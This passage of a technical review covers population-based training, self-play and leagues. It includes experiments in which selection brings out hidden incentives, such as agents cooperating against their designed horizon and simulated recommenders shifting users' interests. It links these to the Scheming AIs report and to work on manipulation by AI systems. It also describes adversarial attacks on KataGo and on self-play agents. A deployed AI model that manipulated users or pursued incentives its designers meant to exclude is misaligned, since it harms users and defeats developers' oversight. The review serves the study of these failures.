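| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did before, cooperating lowers its current reward by 1/2 and raises its next reward by 1. An agent that discounts the next reward by $\gamma$ therefore gains from cooperating only if $\gamma$ is greater than 1/2. Krueger and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0, so the agent should defect. Its policy has a single parameter $\theta$, which a sigmoid function turns into a probability $p$ of defecting. The slope of the expected current reward with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p)/2$, which is always positive, so a policy gradient pushes the agent towards defection from any starting point. Cooperation counts as failure here because the designers meant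 the agent to ignore future rewards.

Without PBT, the learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then used PBT to tune the learning rate, ranking the learners by their performance on the last step of each interval. Learners in large populations now often failed, although their reward and $\gamma$ were unchanged. Failure was more common with larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner for PBT to copy. It was also more common with shorter intervals, which give PBT more chances to copy one.

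### Why selection favoured cooperation

An agent that cooperates with probability $c$ earns an average of $(c-1)/2$ per step. One that cooperates 90% of the time averages −0.05, and one that cooperates 10% of the time averages −0.45. But the 90% cooperator averages 0.4 on the steps when it defects and −0.1 on the steps when it cooperates. Gradient training compares the actions of a single policy, and defection earns more than cooperation there, while PBT compares whole policies, and the more cooperative ones earn more. In Price equation terms, the covariance between cooperation and reward is negative within each policy and positive across the population.

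Krueger and colleagues propose two mechanisms, the simpler of which is that PBT scores agents over a longer period than the gradient does, so the score includes the later benefits of cooperating. To test this, they replaced PBT with a second policy-gradient learner that adjusted the agent to maximise its total reward over the last $T$ steps. Cooperation appeared only when $T$ was greater than 1. A longer time horizon is therefore enough to reveal the incentive without copying or culling.

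However, PBT produced cooperation even when it applied selection after every step. The proposed explanation is that an agent's current policy is correlated with its situation. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step ago and is now receiving the reward for it.

Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. If one switches to defecting, it earns 1/2, and PBT copies it over another agent. At the next step, the copy also earns 1/2, because the agent it replaced had just cooperated, but the original defector earns −1/2. One step later, both defectors earn −1/2 while the cooperators still earn 0, so PBT begins to replace the defectors.

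The control for this mechanism was Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. If the previous action were equally often cooperation and defection, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating. But an agent that tends to repeat itself mostly defects after defecting, for a reward of −1/2, and mostly cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0. In 10 of 30 runs, the two estimates stayed close, at about −0.07, and the agent kept cooperating most of the time. In the other 20, it learned to defect.

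So an agent can fail the test with $\gamma=0$ and no population at all. But this happened only when Krueger and colleagues started the agent in the cooperative state and gave it an artificial memory of defecting for a reward of −1/2. Without this, it always learned to defect.

*Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI models might behave well in training to gain power later, defines an episode as the period that training directly pressures a model to optimise. These results mean that, by this definition, adding PBT lengthens the episode even if $\gamma$ stays at 0, so a developer who looked only at $\gamma$ would misjudge its length. The one-parameter agent does not plan for the future, as selection only gave it a habit whose benefits come later.

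### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy they call context swapping. It runs several copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. An agent that cooperates then improves the next reward of whichever agent arrives after it. Under PBT the two agents compete, so cooperating lowers an agent's relative fitness.

Context swapping reduced failures on both tests almost to the level seen without PBT, and no Q-learning agent ended up mostly cooperating. It worked less well for populations of ten with selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

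### A simulated news recommender

To see whether the same thing could happen in a more realistic setting, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender is a small neural network trained by gradient descent to predict clicks. When it puts an article at the top of a user's page, users of that type become more interested in similar articles. User types that like what they see also come back more often.

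The recommender experiment trained 20 recommenders at a time, each with its own copy of the users. Every ten steps, PBT replaced the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate. PBT did not tune any settings, so this replacement was the only difference between the conditions with and without PBT. This makes the experiment a cleaner test of selection than the smaller ones.

Over 20 trials, PBT raised accuracy faster. It also changed users' interests faster and further, and sped up changes in the mix of users. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left.

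A more accurate recommender might change its users more regardless of how it was trained, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Those trained with PBT changed their users more than those trained without it when accuracy was above 60%, but less when accuracy was low. The researchers suggest that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive.

The simulation makes every recommender change its users to some extent, so it shows only that selection can increase the effect. This result also depends on the mix of users changing faster than their interests do. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) suggests that something similar could happen on real platforms, where repeated retraining and tuning might push recommenders towards manipulating users in the long term, even if each one optimises a short-term measure. This is plausible, but a simulation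 with ten types of user can't show how large the effect would be.

Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the changes in users under PBT, and without PBT it slowed learning. The copies of the user population had drifted apart, so what a recommender learned from one copy no longer suited another. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that developers instead use past data to predict how a recommender would change its users' preferences, and penalise changes outside a range they consider safe. Developers would need a good model of users and would have to judge which changes are acceptable, but they would not need to keep the incentive hidden.

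### PBT's preference for quick gains

PBT can also favour short-term gains over final performance. Jaderberg and colleagues called it greedy when they introduced it, and got poorer results with populations of ten or fewer. The learning rate is the clearest example. Good schedules usually keep it high for much of training, but lowering it tends to improve performance immediately. A network whose learning rate drops too early therefore scores better at the next comparison, and PBT uses it to overwrite networks that would have performed better by the end of training.

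Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, tested PBT on ImageNet, a standard set of images to classify. PBT compared 50 networks every 2,400 training steps, or about every two passes through the images. A hand-tuned schedule keeps the learning rate high for the first 30 passes. New networks trained with the schedules that PBT had found reached an average accuracy of 71.7%, compared with 76.6% for the hand-tuned schedule.

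Their correction, FIRE PBT, divides the networks into sub-populations. One selects for current accuracy, as ordinary PBT does. The others select for networks that improve quickly when training switches to the next sub-population's settings, which usually means a lower learning rate. Suppose two networks both reach 70%, and a period at the lower rate takes one to 71% and the other to 75%. FIRE PBT favours the second network. This choice rests on the assumption that if two networks have similar accuracy and settings, the one improving faster will reach a higher final accuracy.

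Schedules from FIRE PBT reached 76.5%, about the same as the hand-tuned one. With only 22 networks, it reached 76.0%, well above ordinary PBT with 50. It also learned faster than PBT and scored higher on two simulated walking tasks.

Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) examined the problem again in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, using PPO agents on five simulated movement tasks. They compared PBT, which selected agents every million steps, with their own method, MF-PBT, and with random search, which trains the same number of agents (32) with different settings but never copies any of them. The table gives typical scores over seven runs, after 50 million and one billion steps.

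| Task | Random search, 50 million | PBT, 50 million | Random search, 1 billion | PBT, 1 billion | MF-PBT, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

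After 50 million steps, PBT was ahead of random search or very close to it on every task except Humanoid. After a billion steps, it was behind on four of the five tasks. PBT barely improved on Walker2D between those two points.

Poor learning-rate schedules are only part of the explanation. In another experiment, Doulazmi and colleagues gave all 32 agents the same fixed settings, so PBT could only copy parameters. Copying helped on HalfCheetah and Walker2D because it spread the results of lucky exploration, but PBT could still fall behind 32 agents trained independently. Copying can leave most of the population with one agent's way of moving, which may help early in training but get in the way later. In Humanoid, that might be running on one leg, which is hard to unlearn because any change at first makes the robot slower or more likely to fall.

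MF-PBT has four sub-populations, which select every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps. When an agent in a fast sub-population falls behind one from a slower sub-population, it may copy that agent's parameters and settings. Slower sub-populations copy parameters but not settings from faster ones, which protects them from learning rates that have dropped too early. Doulazmi and colleagues left FIRE PBT out of the comparison because it has no public code and its description omits some necessary details.

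### How the scoring interval explains both results

Selection favours whatever has raised an agent's score by the time of the next comparison. In the dilemma, the gradient reflects only the current reward, while cooperation raises the reward one step later. Comparing agents every few steps is therefore enough for selection to favour cooperation. On ImageNet, keeping a high learning rate improves results only after dozens of passes through the images, but PBT compared the networks after two. Selection can thus favour behaviour whose benefits come too late for a learner with $\gamma=0$, but it can miss benefits that a developer would see by waiting until the end of training.

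Shorter intervals between rounds of selection made selection favour the future more in the dilemma, but less in the movement tasks. This is probably because the gradient works against cooperation between rounds. With a learning rate of 0.1, an agent that starts out defecting half the time defects about 50.3% of the time after one step and about 75% of the time after 100 steps. Frequent selection can preserve cooperation before the gradient removes it, and cooperation benefits agents so quickly that most of its benefit arrives within even a short interval. In the movement tasks, the benefits of patience can take hundreds of millions of steps to appear, so a short interval misses most of them.

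Doulazmi and colleagues varied the interval between selections in PBT and found that the best value was 50 million steps on Humanoid and 25 million on HalfCheetah. Most of the versions that selected less often also beat random search, which does no selection during training.

Borghi, Im and Pareschi (2026), in *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, work out what happens at the other extreme, when gradient learning is much faster than selection. For each choice of settings $h$, the parameters $\theta$ then settle into a stable distribution $\mu(\theta \mid h)$ before selection has much effect. Selection acts only on the average fitness under that distribution:

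$$\bar F(h)=\int F(\theta,h)\,\mu(\theta\mid h)\,d\theta$$

In this limit, the parameters an agent inherits have no lasting effect, because gradient training soon moves them to values determined by the agent's settings. Selection can still choose a learning rate, but it can't preserve a behaviour that the gradient removes. Large networks may never converge between comparisons, so most real uses of PBT probably fall between the two extremes.

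A longer interval between selections would therefore have reduced both problems in these experiments, but this may not hold for every hidden incentive. If a recommender's influence on its users took 1,000 steps to increase its reward, selection every 2,000 steps might favour that influence even though selection every ten steps might not.

### Evolved rewards in Capture the Flag

PBT's fitness measure can also match what the designers want more closely than the agents' own reward does. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) used PBT this way to train 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in a version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to take each other's flag and carry it back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins.

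Winning is a poor reward for gradient training because each game gives only one result for 4,500 actions. Agents trained by self-play on wins and losses alone learned nothing. The usual remedy is to give points for useful events during the game, but an agent might then collect points without winning, for example by picking up flags and never bringing them home.

Jaderberg and colleagues used selection to set each agent's reward weights for 13 events, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent, which sends that opponent back to base. Gradient training taught each agent to maximise its own weighted reward, while PBT compared agents by their estimated chance of beating each other. When one agent was clearly stronger, the weaker one copied its policy, reward weights and settings, with occasional changes of 20% up or down. An agent whose reward weights led it to collect points without winning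 would therefore tend to be overwritten.

Early in training, agents gave a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. That reward later shrank, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for an opponent's capture both doubled. Agents also spent more time defending their base towards the end.

Jaderberg and colleagues tested several versions of their agent on "fetch", which is Capture the Flag without opponents, to see what each part of their method contributed. None of the versions had trained on fetch.

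| Version | Flags per match | What it adds to the version above |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play with the game's standard points | 9 | |
| PBT with standard points | 14 | Selection, tuned settings, and varied teammates and opponents |
| PBT with evolved rewards | 23 | Evolved rewards |
| Full agent | 37 | A network that works at two speeds |

Evolving the rewards added nine flags per match. Redesigning the network, which is unrelated to selection, added 14. The five-flag difference between the first two versions is hard to interpret because PBT changed both the selection and which other agents each agent trained with.

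In the full game, the final agents beat strong human players. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) reports a skill rating of almost 1,600 for these agents. Agents trained by self-play stayed below strong humans when rewarded with standard points, and stayed near 500, the level of random play, when rewarded only for winning. DeepMind later built on this population training for AlphaStar.

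The agents still had habits that people could exploit. Two professional game testers practised against them on one map that the agents had never seen. After six hours the testers could win consistently by learning the agents' favourite routes and avoiding them. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25% of games, even after twelve hours of practice. To find out how much of the agents' robustness came from selection, the testers would have to play against agents trained without selection on the same varied maps.

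## League play and self-play in competitive games

The professional testers beat the Capture the Flag agents by finding habits that no training opponent had punished. In a competitive game, an agent's opponents determine which of its mistakes lose it reward. In self-play, an agent trains only against itself and perhaps its past versions, while in a league it trains against a pool of agents. A pool should expose more mistakes, though training one usually takes more compute. The evidence that a pool makes agents hard to exploit is weaker than league play's reputation suggests.

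### Why self-play can go in circles

In a simple strategy game, each player picks one of three openings. Rush attacks early, Defend builds defences, and Expand invests in the economy. The table shows the payoff to the player who chooses the row. The other player gets the negative of that payoff.

| | Against Rush | Against Defend | Against Expand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Defend | 1 | 0 | −1 |
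| Expand | −2 | 1 | 0 |

An agent that always plays Rush and trains against itself will learn that Defend does better. Once both copies play Defend, it will learn to play Expand, and against Expand the best choice is Rush again. The third change therefore returns the agent to its starting strategy, although the training record looks like steady progress because each version beats the one before it. Wherever training stops, an opponent who knows the agent's opening can win 1 or 2 points per game.

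Suppose an agent plays Rush a quarter of the time, Defend half the time and Expand a quarter of the time. Against this mixture, Rush averages −1/2 + 2/4 = 0, Defend averages 1/4 − 1/4 = 0, and Expand averages −2/4 + 1/2 = 0, so no opponent can expect to gain. Two players who both use the mixture are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can do better by changing only its own policy.

Learning in small steps does not take self-play to this mixture. Let $p_a$ be the mixture's probability for opening $a$, $\pi_a$ the agent's current probability, and $r_a$ the payoff of opening $a$ against the current policy. Under the replicator equation, which describes the natural policy gradient,

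$$\frac{d}{dt}\sum_a p_a\log\pi_a=\sum_a p_a\,(r_a-\bar r)=0$$

The sum on the left measures how close the agent is to the mixture (it equals minus their KL divergence, plus a constant). Its rate of change is zero because a policy cannot beat its own copy on average, so $\bar r=0$, and the mixture earns zero against any policy, so $\sum_a p_a r_a=0$. The agent therefore circles the mixture without getting closer. Updates of finite size push it slightly outwards. However, the average of the policies along the circle equals the mixture, which is a good reason to keep old versions.

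Neural networks can get worse against old opponents in a similar way. *AgilePE* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used self-play to train two simulated drones, a pursuer that tries to keep the other in view and an evader that tries to escape. After 10,000 updates, the pursuers in two runs were tested against the evader from the same point in training and kept it in view 73% and 71% of the time. By the end of training, after about 30,000 updates, the pursuers had adapted to newer opponents and kept that earlier evader in view only 54% and 43% of the time.

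### Best responses and PSRO

A best response to an opponent is a policy that earns the highest possible average payoff against it. Exploitability measures how much a best response can win. For a two-player game with different roles, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define it as

$$\mathrm{expl}(\pi)=\tfrac12\Big(\max_{\pi_1'}J(\pi_1',\pi_2)-\min_{\pi_2'}J(\pi_1,\pi_2')\Big)$$

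where $J$ is the first player's expected return, and $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the agent's policies in the two roles. This is what the worst possible opponent would win per game if it played each role half the time. In large games nobody can compute it exactly, so researchers freeze the agent, train an attacker against it and report how often the attacker wins. The result is only a lower bound, because a better attacker might exist.

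Fictitious play, an algorithm from the 1950s, uses best responses to escape the circle. Each new policy is a best response to the average of all the earlier ones. Karthikeyan and Pant (2025), in *DiffFP*, write the update of the average as

$$\bar\pi_{k+1}=\frac{k}{k+1}\,\bar\pi_k+\frac{1}{k+1}\,\pi_{\mathrm{BR}}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{BR}}$ is the best response to the opponent's current average. In two-player zero-sum games, the exploitability of the average falls towards zero, though often slowly.

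Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, choose opponents more carefully. PSRO keeps a pool of policies and plays them against each other to fill in a payoff table. It computes the equilibrium mixture from the table, trains a best response to that mixture by reinforcement learning, and adds the result to the pool. If the pool in the example starts with only Rush, the best response is Defend. With Rush and Defend in the pool, the equilibrium is to play Defend every time, so PSRO adds Expand next. With all three openings in the pool, the equilibrium is the mixture of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and no new policy can gain against it.

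Real games have far more than three strategies, and each policy added to the pool requires solving a full reinforcement-learning problem. Karthikeyan and Pant point out that developers with a finite budget have to stop training each best response early, which fills the pool with undertrained policies. PSRO's guarantee applies to good best responses, so it offers little assurance when training is cut short.

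### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar, which DeepMind described in 2019, reached the top rank of human play in StarCraft II. Its agents first learned to imitate human games, then trained by reinforcement learning in a league with three roles (summarised in Ding, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning*). Main agents, which the developers intend to keep, train against themselves and past versions of every agent in the league. Main exploiters train to beat the main agents. League exploiters train against all past members to find weaknesses that the whole league shares.

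An exploiter does not have to be a good all-round player. If the main agents have stopped preparing for an early attack, a main exploiter that can only attack early will beat them until they relearn the defence.

The league also chose opponents according to past results, a method known as prioritised fictitious self-play. In the version that Tang and colleagues used, the chance of drawing opponent $i$ is

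$$q_i=(1-\epsilon)\frac{f_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j f_j^{\beta}}+\frac{\epsilon}{K}$$

where $f_i$ is how often the learner fails against that opponent, $K$ is the size of the pool, $\beta$ sets how strongly failures count, and $\epsilon$ keeps every opponent in use. With $\beta=1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, three opponents against which the learner fails 50%, 10% and 0% of the time would appear in about 78%, 18% and 3% of games. Another version, also from AlphaStar, gives each opponent the weight $x(1-x)$, where $x$ is the learner's win rate. It favours even matches, which helps a weak learner that would otherwise face opponents it almost never beats.

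DeepMind tested simpler versions of the league in ablations, which are experiments that leave out parts of a method. Plain self-play still produced a highly rated player, but it was more likely to lose to some of its own past versions. Adding exploiters made the main agents stronger. These ablations changed the agents' opponents but not how the agents learned.

### Attacks on self-play agents

A self-play agent can be very strong and still lose to an opponent trained only to beat it. Adam Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this in 2019 with simulated humanoid robots that had learned through self-play to compete in physical contests, such as running past an opponent that tries to block the way. They froze one robot's policy and trained a new opponent against it. The new opponent often won by falling to the ground in a strange posture instead of blocking, and observing this posture made the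 first robot stumble.

The best-known case is KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go. Both players in Go can see the whole board, so a perfect player would not need to randomize its moves, and the cycles in the example are not built into the game in the same way. But when a program plays against a copy of itself, the two can still share a weakness that neither exploits.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games when it played at superhuman strength. The attackers were not good at Go, but they won by steering KataGo into positions where it misjudged the safety of a large ring of its own stones and lost them. The attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out unaided.

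Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already introduced one of them, by starting a small share of the program's self-play games (0.08% at first, later a few tenths of a percent) from positions typical of the attack. The updated program no longer lost to the original attacker but lost to new ones.

As another defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against an attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. They also replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches, with a transformer, in case the convolutional design was causing the vulnerability. Ring attacks also beat the transformer.

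| Defended program | Kind of attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Not based on rings | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, new attacker | Ring | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds, last attacker in the series | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |

KataGo is already superhuman when it examines 64 positions per move, so all of these programs were playing far above human level. The 91% attacker used only 6% as much computation as KataGo's own training, and the 81% attacker used less than 5% as much as its target. More search made the programs harder to beat, but they were still vulnerable even at 65,536 positions per move.

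The nine-round procedure is essentially a small league with one main agent and one main exploiter. With enough search, the final program won most of its games against each of the eight earlier attackers. But every attacker used some version of the ring attack, and the versions were similar enough that a person could defend against all of them in much the same way. The program learned to stop the versions it met but not the ring attack in general. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the underlying cause, and conclude that defences need to generalise better and training needs more variety. A league with many independently trained exploiters might provide that variety, but they did not test one.

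### Three measures of robustness

In studies of leagues, claims that an agent is robust often rest on quite different tests. Some studies test the agent against its training pool or similar agents. Others use unfamiliar opponents, such as people or programs built in another way. The hardest test uses an attacker trained specifically against the frozen agent.

These tests can give very different results for the same agent. An agent that always plays Rush wins 2 points per game in a pool where everyone plays Expand, but only breaks even against a stranger who plays the equilibrium mixture. It loses 1 point per game to a trained attacker, which learns to play Defend. Every policy in this game breaks even against the equilibrium mixture, so doing so is weak evidence of robustness.

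### Varied opponents and strangers

Drone racing offers some of the best evidence that training against varied opponents helps agents perform against unfamiliar ones. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes agents trained with PPO for races between four drones. The league agent trained for 200 million steps, which took about 27 hours on one graphics processor. It raced past versions of itself 75% of the time and agents from a fixed pool of 20 the rest of the time. Four agents in the pool had trained alone, and the other 16 came from a run in which four agents trained together. The league had no exploiters and did not copy or cull its learners.

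In 64,000 simulated races between agents from five training methods, the league agent completed more of its races than any other agent. Agents that trained alone flew the fastest laps, at 4.93 seconds on average, but crashed in most of their races. The league agent averaged 4.96 seconds. An agent that trained only against its own past versions averaged 5.06 seconds and completed about 80% of its races. The agents that trained alone won most often, so they might still be the better choice if only first place counted.

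Geles and colleagues also raced each agent against copies of itself. The agents that had learned together avoided one another almost perfectly, but when one of them raced against its own copies, average completion fell to about 60%. They had adapted to particular partners, which is also a problem in cooperative games. The league agent and the one trained against its past versions both averaged about 90% completion against their own copies.

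The simulated test somewhat favours the league agent, because the opponents were the same kinds of agent as those in the league's fixed pool, and the agent trained only against past versions of itself had never raced them. Races against a five-time Swiss national champion are a better test against an unfamiliar opponent. In five one-on-one races on a real track, the league agent always finished, while the champion completed 53% of the distance on average. This is partly because the champion was usually behind and taking risks to catch up. Nobody tested the league agent against an opponent trained to make it crash.

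Preparing an agent for unfamiliar opponents can have a drawback, as *ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) shows. Kumar trained agents to play Exploding Kittens, a two-player card game with hidden cards and a lot of luck, for 1.25 million games per run. Two of the training recipes differed in a single setting. In one, at least 40% of opponent choices had to come from a fixed set of outsiders, which included earlier agents, a rule-based program and a random player. In the other, the agent's own past versions could gradually displace the outsiders.

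| Measure | No minimum share of outsiders | At least 40% outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate of two language models against the agents (lower is better) | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Agents' win rate against the rule-based program | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| Agents' win rate against the random player | 89.7% | 93.9% |
| Average rank among the 20 best trained agents | 14.0 | 17.7 |

The language models are the only opponents in the table that the agents had not trained against, since both recipes included the rule-based program and the random player. The language models' win rate halved, a large effect, but the agents ranked worse among other trained agents. Ananda Kumar suggests that an agent that plays mostly against its own past versions learns to beat strong players with a similar style, while one that regularly plays against outsiders learns to handle unfamiliar play. That is plausible, but each recipe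 had only one random seed, and the comparison uses only three agents from one recipe and five from the other.

In an earlier round, 50 of the trained agents all played one another, and 15% of the possible trios among the top 20 formed cycles, in which each agent beat one of the other two and lost to the other. Coin flips would produce cycles in 25% of trios, so the ranking carries information, but no single ranking can describe all the results. Some of the cycles are probably due to chance, since many of the matches were close. The choice of champion also depended on the scoring, as the agent that won the most games came eighth by number of opponents beaten.

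The evidence from poker is firmer because each method was run with eight seeds. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) starts from a league that drops its lowest-rated member whenever the learner overtakes it. The researchers added a set of deliberately weak players, a store of the learner's past versions, and a memory of earlier hands against the same opponent. Training for Leduc Hold'em, a small version of poker, took about 12 hours per seed on one graphics processor. Against weak players it had never met, the new agent won about 1.16 big blinds (a standard unit of betting) per hand, roughly twice what the league alone achieved. When Murgoci and colleagues hid the earlier hands from the agent, its winnings fell to 0.52 big blinds per hand.

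Much of the benefit therefore came from recognising an opponent's style during play. Training against varied opponents made this skill worth learning, but an agent without the memory could not have benefited as much. The new agent also nearly broke even against an equilibrium player. As the Rush example shows, that result does not rule out a weakness that an attacker could find. Exploiting a weak player usually means departing from the equilibrium strategy, and an opponent that pretends to be weak might take advantage of that.

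### Small training budgets

A varied pool can also slow learning. Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, trained agents for a four-player card game on a laptop, with 320,000 games per run. Some agents trained against copies of their current policy, others against past versions, and others only against a rule-based program called Smart. Patwa then tested each agent in 1,000 games against three copies of a scripted player, where an average player would win 25%.

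| PPO agent's training opponents | Against random play | Against a greedy program | Against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Past versions | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

Surprisingly, training only against Smart gave the worst result against Smart. Patwa suggests that a predictable opponent leads the learner through too few kinds of position. Another likely cause is that each game provided about a quarter as much data, because the agent learned from only one seat against Smart but from all four in current self-play.

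With PPO, training against the current policy beats training against past versions by only one to three points. Chance could explain a gap that small, given one seed and 1,000 games per test. Another learning method showed gaps of four to six points in the same direction, which makes the result a bit more convincing. Patwa's explanation is that games against old versions use up limited training on mistakes the agent has already learned to punish. With more training, the variety of opponents might help.

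Tang and colleagues compared similar methods with much more data, close to four billion steps for each drone. With equal data, current self-play gave the best average results against opponents also trained by reinforcement learning. But a simple scripted pursuer kept evaders trained by current self-play in view 12.3% of the time, compared with 6.1% for evaders trained against a uniform sample of past opponents and 5.3% for those that faced their hardest past opponents more often. Similarly, in Exploding Kittens, the training that worked best against other learners was not the best against an outsider. Tang and colleagues had only two seeds per method, so the exact order could easily change.

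### Leagues against trained attackers

Researchers have compared leagues with simpler methods in fighting games, using both ratings and trained attackers. *FightLadder* (2024) introduced a set of these games for testing agents, and Ding reports the Street Fighter II results in detail. All the methods used PPO and started from the same agent, which had trained against the game's hardest built-in opponent. A new PPO attacker then trained against the best agent from each method. The table gives separate figures for agents on the left and right of the screen. A lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to an expected win rate of about 91%.

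| Method | Training steps, in millions | Best Elo rating | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 46 / 46 | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 647 / 630 | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |
| Built-in opponent | None | 1395 / 1541 | Not tested |

Based on their ratings, the league's best left-hand agent should beat the best right-hand agent from independent PPO in about 95% of games. But the league used about 14 times as many training steps. The independent learners had already stopped improving, so extra steps might not have helped them much, but the comparison still doesn't separate the effect of the league from that of more training.

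The league's advantage almost disappeared against trained attackers. Its agents lost to an attacker 94% of the time on both sides, slightly better than independent PPO on the left and slightly worse on the right. The agent that all the methods started from lost 99% of the time, so multi-agent training helped a little. People also beat the trained agents fairly consistently with simple tactics. A developer who looked only at ratings would have badly overestimated how hard the league's agents were to exploit.

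Rudolph and colleagues avoid the uncertainty of trained attackers by using games small enough for exact calculation. The five games are a version of Liar's Dice and four board games, based on tic-tac-toe and Hex, in which players cannot see each other's moves. Each game has about 6 million to 27 million situations that a player can tell apart. They compared PPO and two similar policy-gradient methods with four methods from game theory, including PSRO and a neural version of fictitious play. Every run lasted 10 million steps. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method in each game, then ran the best five again with ten new seeds, for about 7,000 runs in total.

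None of the game-theoretic methods outperformed the ordinary policy gradients on exploitability. PSRO did poorly in three of the games, and in another it found an exact equilibrium with only some seeds. Direct matches between the agents gave similar results.

This seems to contradict the idea that self-play goes in circles, but the successful methods did more than follow the plain gradient. One of them, magnetic mirror descent, chooses each new policy by

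$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathrm{E}_{a\sim\pi}[q(a)]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t)$$

Here $q(a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$, $\rho$ is a fixed reference policy, and $\alpha$ and $\eta$ set the strength of the two penalties. The middle term pulls the policy towards $\rho$. If $\rho$ chooses all actions equally often, this term rewards unpredictability, as the entropy bonus in PPO does. The last term limits the size of each step, much as PPO does.

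In the game with three openings, this pull turns the circle into an inward spiral. With $\alpha=0.1$ and small enough steps, the agent settles at about 27% Rush, 50% Defend and 23% Expand. An attacker can then win only about 0.03 points per game, compared with at least 1 point against an agent that always plays the same opening. Rudolph and colleagues used a stronger pull than is common in single-agent training, and they suggest that PPO may have looked weak in earlier comparisons because it was badly tuned. Patwa also found that a moderate entropy bonus raised the win rate against Smart in Big 2 from 37.1% to 43.5%.

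The results are strong evidence that an agent can become hard to exploit without a population, at least in games of this size. They are weaker evidence against populations in general, because four of the five games are fairly similar, Rudolph and colleagues tested only the original version of PSRO, and preliminary runs suggested that every method would keep improving after 10 million steps. PSRO must divide its steps among many best responses, so a short run probably hurts it more than it hurts PPO. None of the runs included a league with exploiters like AlphaStar's. Games such as Go and StarCraft are far too large for exact calculation, and in Go the known failures come from positions the program never learned to judge, which an entropy bonus may do little to fix.

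## Experiments on cooperation and honest signalling

In Go or a fighting game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so training never rewards an agent for helping its opponent. In many other tasks, agents can all do better by helping each other, though each may do even better by letting the others do the work. Whether selection produces helpful, selfish or deceptive agents depends on conditions that experimenters can vary. Some of the clearest evidence comes from small robots with simple neural networks, which researchers evolved using genetic algorithms without gradient training.

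In *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, Floreano and Keller (2010) distinguish cooperation, which benefits both the helper and the recipient, from altruism, which lowers the helper's own fitness. In the experiments they describe, groups of ten robots pushed tokens towards a wall. A large token took at least two robots to move and gave every robot in the group one point, while a small token gave one point only to the robot that pushed it. When the arena held only large tokens, the robots evolved to push them together in all 20 runs. When it held both kinds, groups of unrelated robots pushed the small tokens, which were easier to move and gave the pusher just as many points. According to *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, groups of related robots, whose networks were more alike than those of robots from different groups,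 pushed the large tokens even though this lowered their own fitness.

### Light signals near food and poison

Signalling raises the same conflict, because useful information can help a rival. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) put colonies of ten simulated robots in an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both shone red, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. Each robot could switch on a blue light that the others could see. Every twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost one if it was at the poison. Lighting up near the food helped other robots find it, but only eight of the ten could fit around it, so a robot that attracted a crowd could get pushed away.

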